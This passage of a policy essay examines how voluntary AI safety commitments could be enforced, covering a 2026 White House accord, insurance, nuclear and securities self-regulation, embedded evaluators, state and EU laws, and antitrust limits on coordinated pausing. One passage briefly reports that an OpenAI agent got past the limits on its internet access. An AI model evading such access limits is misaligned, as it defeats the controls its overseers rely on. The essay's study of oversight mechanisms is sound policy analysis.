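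2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) finds that the pact's central idea is much the same as in 2023, when companies also agreed to monitor themselves. He quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms. Buchanan says the Biden administration knew pledges alone wouldn't be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Sanger also argues that the warning systems the companies built in the meantime have clearly failed, since almost all of the recent incidents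 were discovered after the fact.

The outside auditor and the board committee are more specific than anything in the 2023 list. Sanger describes a commitment to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, but the third layer as quoted is only a partnership with an auditor or evaluator. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first signatories in 2023 but are not among the six.

The accord names no penalty for a company that doesn't comply and gives no details of enforcement, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight and lists what companies "should" do. The accord's closing paragraph is firmer, with the companies declaring themselves committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.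 Trump called the document morally binding and said the companies would be "policing each other". Under the four layers, though, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor it hires, and none has any power over another.

Opinions differ on whether such a document is worth having. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves some questions unanswered. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard, sees it as an attempt to look responsive to public fears without giving up the view that regulation impedes innovation.

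On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) passes on a report by the news outlet Semafor that they had set official deadlines for four central goals. The White House statement, which CNA quotes, is less uniform:

| Step | Date | How firm is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
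| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Agreed, but only the announcement is due |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

The distinction between an aim and a promise is easy to lose. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the same meeting, says the companies promised to set up the board committee by the end of January. But a company whose committee hasn't met by then can truthfully say that it missed an aim rather than broke a promise.

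Even where the dates are firm, the scope of the controls and audits is unsettled. The controls are meant to monitor models around "critical areas", but IT之家 notes that nobody has fully defined these. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* gives cybersecurity and biological security as examples. It adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and consider it important to develop audit standards. The first auditors may well start work before anyone has agreed on what an audit involves. A developer that doubts a particular test can leave it out of its own standards and its auditor's contract.

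Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state what counts as success, suit each company's role, and let the public check the results. The accord defines success better than the 2023 list does, at least for the steps with firm dates. It does less well at suiting each company's role, because the same four layers apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to companies that mainly train and sell models. It makes little progress on public checking, because the auditor reports to the company's own board and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues suggested a public report within about six months of signing. Without one, outsiders will probably be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor was allowed to see or whether the company acted on the findings.

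### Cheap promises and costly ones

The number of kept promises is a poor measure of how well promises bind, because developers may have promised things they would have done anyway. Eastland notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and some of the other signatories had already committed to independent evaluators before they signed the accord. If they have auditors in January, they might have had them without the accord.

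Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be bound by its promises, and always keep them, or to do only what suits it. If there was a 90 percent chance that a promised step would suit the company anyway, seeing the company take it raises the outsider's confidence that the company is bound from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If that chance was 10 percent, the outsider's confidence rises to 91 percent. Keeping one promise that probably didn't suit the company is therefore stronger evidence than keeping many convenient ones.

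There are few recorded cases in which such a promise was burdensome to keep, and two of the clearest come from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company introduced its stricter safeguards before it was sure that its policy required them, and Karnofsky credits the policy with the resulting protection against jailbreaks. Nine months later the company gave up its promise to pause.

The two decisions may have differed because building safeguards took money and staff time, while a pause would also have let rivals get ahead. The money and staff time are like the 6 that a firm pays to run the virus test. Falling behind rivals is like the 5 that a firm loses when it runs the test alone, except that the loss could have been far larger. Promises without penalties may hold up reasonably well when keeping them takes money and staff time, but badly when it lets rivals get ahead. Two decisions by one company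 can't establish that, but it is what one would expect from the models of racing.

Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group. They scored only companies that had signed, and nobody knows how those companies would have behaved if the White House had never asked. Researchers could score companies that refused to sign, or apply the 30 indicators to what each signatory had published before July 2023. Neither comparison would be perfect, because companies choose whether to sign and have published more about safety since then, but a large jump on the costly indicators soon after signing would be hard to explain without the commitments. Companies can also show restraint without promising it to the government. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, days before the accord existed, after one of its agents got past the limits on its internet access.

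Wildeford's best argument for voluntary commitments is that a promise with no penalty today may gain one later, once enough companies have made the practice normal. Airlines adopted common safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. This works only if most companies keep up the practice in the meantime. If they relax it together because their rivals have, courts and legislators will have a weaker standard to borrow.

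A public promise with a date and a visible result may be enough to bind a developer to a rule that it believes in or gives up little by following. But the record contains no clear case of a developer keeping to a rule it doubted when that rule slowed it down in a close race.

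## What would make a commitment enforceable?

Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause, so it never had to break it. A comparison of ways to bind a developer therefore needs to cover how a firm can leave the commitment, as well as who detects a breach, who judges it and what consequences follow.

What triggers the penalty also matters when a developer doubts the rule. The threat of damages after an accident won't persuade a firm to run a virus test that it thinks prevents no accidents, but a penalty for skipping the test costs the firm the same whatever it believes.

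### One pause with four kinds of backing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) compares several ways of enforcing a single scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The scheme is demanding for a doubting developer, which may have to stop work because a rival's model failed a test that the doubting developer considers meaningless.

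In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it, so the fifth developer could carry on and accept some bad press. In the second, the developers agree to pause under set conditions. If the fifth developer carried on, it would be breaking an agreement, but the others would have to find out. In the third, the same auditor runs the tests for all the developers, so none of them can hide a bad score or interpret it generously. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so a developer can't escape them by declining to sign.

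The versions that rely on agreements between rivals have to comply with competition law. The main instruments for backing such a scheme compare as follows:

| Instrument | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | What it costs | How a firm leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with set damages | The other parties or their auditor | A court or arbitrator | The agreed sum | When the contract ends, or by mutual consent |
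| Deposit | An auditor | Whoever holds the money | The deposit | After a notice period |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The body or its members | The board | The benefits of membership | By resigning |
| Insurance condition | The insurer | The insurer, then a court | A higher premium or no cover | By going uninsured, if the law allows it |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its inspectors | Its own panels, with appeal to a government agency | A fine or exclusion from the business | By closing that business |
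| Statute | An agency, auditors or employees | An agency or court | A fine or an order to stop | By leaving the jurisdiction |

### Contracts, deposits and insurance

Suppose the two firms in the numerical example sign a contract to run the virus test, and one of them skips it. The other firm's payoff falls from 4 to −6, because it loses 5 in business and 5 in extra accident risk. To recover the full 10 in an ordinary lawsuit, it would have to prove that the test works, which would reopen the original disagreement. The firms can avoid this by agreeing on the damages in advance. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to prove, but they reject a sum that serves only to punish. They would probably enforce a clause for 10 here and reject one for 1,000.

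The people who would suffer most from an accident aren't parties to this contract, so the damages don't cover their losses. The two firms can also agree to cancel the contract whenever both find it inconvenient.

With a deposit, each firm pays money to a neutral holder and gets it back when an auditor confirms that the firm ran the test. Nobody has to sue a firm that skips the test, and a firm that runs short of cash can't avoid the penalty, because it has already paid. The condition has to be simple, though. An auditor can easily tell whether a firm ran the test by 1 March, but it is harder to tell whether the firm tried hard enough to draw out its model's abilities. A doubting developer could reasonably want an appeal before it lost its money over that judgment.

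An insurer can also make the test a condition of cover. Suppose a developer must insure against 200 units of harm to outsiders, and the insurer thinks the test lowers the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. The insurer can then lower the premium by up to 10 if the developer runs the test. The test costs 6, so with the full discount even a developer that expects no safety benefit saves 4, and the insurer's estimate of the test in effect replaces the developer's. An insurer that shared the developer's doubt would offer no discount. That may be an advantage, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the test.

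Insurance can also make firms less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this effect causes. Insurers can inspect their customers, make them pay part of each loss, and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms. Trout thinks insurance could do a lot to reduce catastrophic AI risks, but probably only if the government intervenes. His preferred law would make developers buy cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally from a single mutual insurer that they own jointly. It would forbid a developer from using an insurer it owns alone, since the developer would then be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, although he says the company didn't fund the research.

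### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for American chemical companies, launched a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public no longer distinguished between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes, found that trade associations impose them when people think an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

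Members had to adopt the code, which listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by phasing out a solvent, or just by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

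King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including the years just before the code. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business. Factories that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, so a firm couldn't look clean merely because it was small or made harmless products.

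Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they also polluted more than their size and business would predict. In the main comparison, they then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that method could learn only from the firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish that the code did harm, but it found no sign that the code helped. (Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.)

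The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990. Members of the code were improving no faster than before, so the acceleration came from companies outside it, possibly because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to them. Someone who looked only at the industry total might have mistakenly credited the code.

A member that disputed one of the practices had little need to argue, because the chemical association let companies move at their own pace and only offered help to slow ones. In an AI association run like this, the fifth developer could put off the virus test indefinitely and look the same to outsiders as the four that ran it. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". The chemical code later added compulsory compliance and audits, which Nick Basta describes in a trade magazine, but their study ends too early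 to show whether those worked.

### Nuclear power: inspectors with insurers and a regulator behind them

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. INPO had no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, pointed out. But according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry gave it ample power to put pressure on individual members, because utilities realised that one company's mistake would affect them all. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the government regulator.)

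INPO finds problems by sending its own staff and experienced people from other companies to inspect each plant. Members help write the standards, but INPO has the final say. It gives plants confidential numerical grades. Once a year, it shows the utilities' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.

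According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor grade can also bring higher insurance premiums, complaints that go as far as the company's board, changes of leadership, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. A utility can in theory leave INPO, but Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear regulation, says it would then find insurance nearly impossible to get. American plants also in effect insure one another, because a federal law makes all of them contribute if an accident at any one of them causes very large damage.

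Some members challenged INPO in its first five years. According to the CSIS slides, senior executives reviewed the complaints, then gave INPO more authority and demanded more accountability. This is almost the opposite of what happened with Responsible Care. Companies that haven't yet joined are freer to object. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at membership.

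The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, but nobody can say how much of that is due to INPO and how much to the NRC, which regulated the same plants. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because chief executives are involved, it focuses only on safety, and it is independent of both its members and the regulator. King and Lenox stress that it had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC could punish those who misbehaved. AI has about as few leading companies as INPO had members. But utilities gained little business from each other by skimping on safety, whereas an AI developer that skips a test may take a rival's customers.

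### Securities: delegated legal power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, oversees securities brokers and dealers in the United States. The law generally requires firms that trade with the public to belong to it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

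Members that dislike a proposed FINRA rule can object to the SEC, which normally has to approve it. Once the rule is in force, members have to follow it even if they still doubt it, or face discipline. They can appeal that discipline within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The brokerage Alpine Securities challenged FINRA's right to expel it, and in 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A member can therefore get an independent review before it loses its business.

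Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA for AI in the summer of 2026. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and because a public agency, the SEC, supervises it. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. A body that enforced only the AI industry's own standards would be even weaker.

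### Evaluators inside the company

All these instruments depend on somebody noticing a breach, and much of what an AI developer does is invisible from outside. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing the industry down. One step, which he considers essential for verification, is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies and give them employee-like access. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The other two steps are common standards and limits on pace within democratic countries, which he says would need government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

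Anthropic committed to this voluntarily and put it into practice on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a much narrower role and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

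UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. But CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes their steps but thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

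Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread.

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. A smaller evaluator that needed a developer's fees would have a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

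If one in five approved evaluators is lenient, all developers may choose a lenient evaluator when allowed to, but only about a fifth of them would get one if an agency assigned evaluators at random. Anthropic seemed to accept this reasoning in June, when it proposed rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping around, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. But Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic privately showed lawmakers would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests a compromise in which developers choose accredited verifiers but also undergo government-assigned audits.

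Embedded evaluators can reveal that the fifth developer never ran the virus test, but they can't fine the developer or stop a release. Unless someone else imposes a penalty, their report leads only to bad publicity.

### Laws that could penalise a breach

California's SB 53, already in force, penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This may encourage developers to promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes them as one submission for the law and another "for real". This is legal, and many careful companies would do the same, but a court can enforce only the compliance framework, which is the more cautious document. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January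 2027.

An Illinois law, SB 315, adds a requirement for independent audits, which hadn't yet begun to apply as of early December 2026. California will soon start to approve and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. An audit makes the state more likely to learn of a breach. But if the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, the audit doesn't hold the developer to any rule beyond those it chose.

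State laws have so far avoided most of the rules that companies dispute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. In Congress, two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight and independent evaluation of frontier AI, on 23 July 2026, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

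A commitment could also be enforced through the Federal Trade Commission Act, a federal law that doesn't mention AI but forbids companies to deceive consumers about things that matter to them. A developer that advertised its virus test and secretly skipped it might break this law in any state. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier order on privacy. The ban on deception doesn't cover a developer that openly refuses to run the test, and a vague promise is hard to prove false.

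The European Union binds doubting developers more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the act still binds both. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The duties began in August 2025, and under the act's original timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

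Meta's refusal therefore changed how it has to prove compliance but didn't release it from the underlying duty. If the virus test were part of the code, the fifth developer could decline it and offer laboratory trials instead. The Commission would then have to judge whether those trials were good enough, and it would have few established methods for doing so.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation that would go well beyond these laws. The fullest account of its five principles is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

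1. Developers would have to assess risks before they release a model, and also when they start to train it or use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models. The authorities could stop a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Developers would have to give independent evaluators employee-like access.
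4. After a large jump in ability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The authorities could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without the matching safety and security.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would mainly help detect breaches. The power to stop a model supplies an outside judge and may deter a rich company more than a fine would. The waiting period is meant to give researchers time to study each model and so prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It also suits a doubting developer unusually well, because an evaluator with access to the company's records could verify the wait without relying on a disputed test score. The parties would still have to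 agree on what counts as a large jump.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make the next generation more capable. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. It can reverse either decision on its own.

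Amodei thinks a company that sets an example on safety influences other companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The recruiting pressure depends on how much the other company wants those recruits, and a voluntary accord binds only its signatories. A statute would also bind a company that cared about neither the recruits nor the accord.

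Even a statute wouldn't cover everyone. Anthropic's June proposal applied only to developers that train with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company with a dangerous model would be exempt until somebody lowered the thresholds, and a foreign one might still be beyond the law's reach. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

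Critics question both the plan and its author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages companies to cut corners, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but sees nothing in it yet that would stop a company from gaming its risk reports. The leaked draft bill adds to this worry, because critics thought it set the bar for blocking a model so high that no one would ever use the power.

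### How long would a regulator take?

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) describes enforceable standards as a well-established approach, citing FINRA and a similar body for the electricity grid. Both bodies work under federal agencies with established powers, but an AI version would need a law from Congress, an agency able to supervise it, inspectors who understand frontier models, and a set of approved rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that no public body has the necessary technical and legal capacity, and they want Congress to create one. Such a body would be a sounder basis for regulation, but creating it could take years, and developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

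A government might test frontier models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on private assessors that would have to start from scratch. It suggests that direct government assessment could be faster, since there are only about five frontier developers. The framework would also require CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, to test a model before its release. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. If five developers each released two models a year and CAISI could finish only four tests on time, six of the ten models could be released before testing was complete.

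The government can act much faster with powers it already has. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Such regulation would also give the fifth developer little chance to argue its case.

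The utilities set up INPO in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident, but the NRC could already close plants and insurers already covered them. No American agency has comparable standing power over AI models, and Trout doubts that insurers will cover the worst AI risks unless the law requires developers to buy that coverage.

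## Does competition law let rivals bind one another?

As long as no American agency can impose a shared rule on AI developers, the developers could try to impose one on each other, but competition law limits what competitors may agree to. If the five developers promised each other to hold back any model that failed the virus test, their customers could sue them over the agreement, and might win even if the test worked.

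The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and only the Justice Department can prosecute a violation as a crime. A developer that satisfies one of these parties can still face a lawsuit from another.

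### What counts as an agreement?

Section 1 applies only when two or more firms agree. A developer that pauses on its own doesn't violate it, even if its rivals then decide to pause too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone isn't enough to support a claim.

Firms can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand, and they largely went along with it. The Supreme Court accepted this as evidence of an agreement among them.

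In the numerical example, either firm can lawfully say that it will run the test whatever the other does, but this gives the other firm no reason to run it. Saying that it will run the test if the other does would provide a reason, but that is an offer, and accepting it makes an agreement.

Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing. A pause that the law requires carries no legal risk, truly voluntary pausing carries little, and a contract to pause carries a considerable amount. The version with a mutual auditor is harder to classify because each developer signs only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test can still stop its rivals' work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for lenient treatment.

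### Condemned outright or weighed for its effects

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants can't excuse it by showing they had a good reason.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

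The rule of reason lets a court weigh only those benefits of an agreement that help competition. If customers would pay 3 more for a model that has passed the virus test, a court could count that as a benefit, because the test helps them choose a better product. The court would have much more trouble counting a lower risk to people who have never used the model, even though protecting them is much of the reason for a shared rule.

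### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. AI companies make much the same argument when they say competition pushes them to skimp on safety.

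In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competition made buildings less safe. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry that considers competition too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exception. The Court thought a general exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. All eight justices who took part agreed that the society had broken the law.

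The engineers' rule restricted price competition on every project, however simple, and didn't set any standard for the work. A requirement that a building withstand a certain load would have been easier to defend. Likewise, AI developers can more easily defend a rule about a particular danger in a model than one justified by a general claim that they compete too hard.

### Standards and dissenters

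Private bodies write safety standards for products from boilers to electrical wiring, and courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. A standard can help customers compare products and help products work together. Since 2004 a federal law has guaranteed this treatment to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part.

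A biased process can lose this leniency. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), producers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited some 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes. They won the vote 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. An AI standard would invite a similar challenge if the leading developers chose a test that suited their own models.

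The legal risk rises again when the group punishes a member or outsider that disagrees. A company can ignore a voluntary standard and see whether customers mind. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. To enforce the agreement, their guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal and compared the guild to a private government.

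Courts have since become more tolerant of some sanctions. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because no one had shown that the cooperative controlled anything the member needed to compete. By that reasoning, expelling the fifth developer from an industry forum would be less risky than persuading every cloud company to refuse it chips.

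Competition law can also weaken the contract with set damages. If one firm skips the test and the other sues for the agreed 10, the first can argue that the contract was an illegal restraint of trade. A court won't order a firm to do what the Sherman Act forbids, so this defence could work even for a firm that signed the contract willingly.

A developer that doubts the test also creates a legal risk for the firms that want it to sign. If its internal messages call the test worthless, a plaintiff could use them to argue that the agreement had little to do with safety.

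### Four agreements compared

These principles suggest the following ranking, though no court has yet decided such a case about AI:

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share incident reports | Rule of reason, with low risk | Exchanging prices, release dates or business plans |
| Adopt a common test | Rule of reason, as for a technical standard | A biased choice of test, or punishing firms that use another |
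| Delay releases until models pass | Uncertain | Making every firm wait when one model fails |
| Cap the speed of development | Probably condemned outright | Already the riskiest of the four |

The best support for sharing incident reports is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the comparison with AI is reasonable for information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques, but much weaker for release timing or the pace of development.

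In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of joint testing, each running its own evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. A shared test is legally safest if each company decides for itself what to do with the result.

An agreement to delay releases limits each developer's freedom to decide when to release a model. Defenders could call it a minimum quality standard, like a rule against selling cars without brakes, while opponents could call it a limit on output, because customers get fewer models or get them later. It fits the description of a quality standard better if each developer has to wait only for its own model to pass a safety test and can use a different test that is also reliable.

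A cap on speed is hard to describe as a quality standard because it applies even to a developer whose models have passed every test. OpenAI's proposed limits based on perplexity would face this problem if developers adopted them by private agreement. A partial precedent dates from 1969, when the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The suit shows how prosecutors saw a pact to slow technology, but the companies settled before trial, so no court ruled on it.

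### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to end the agreement.

The alleged agreement is mostly public. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the events. Amodei published his essay calling for coordination on 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the competitive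 pressure not to slow down alone, and a working group that they say has met regularly since then.

The plaintiffs also treat the companies' remarks about the law as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman then said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs present the waiver request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

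That seems a harsh reading of a request for legal permission, and Altman's words could describe either a plan to cooperate on safety or a plan to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him saying that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down, and they don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. But they argue that competitors can't make that decision among themselves, which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement to slow down, the companies' good intentions may not help much.

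Proving an agreement will be difficult. Musk's three words don't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step in Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, but evaluators don't by themselves slow development. The plaintiffs have no internal documents showing that any company promised another to delay a model. Making such a promise in public wouldn't protect the companies, but they can plausibly say that they expressed the same opinion and then acted separately.

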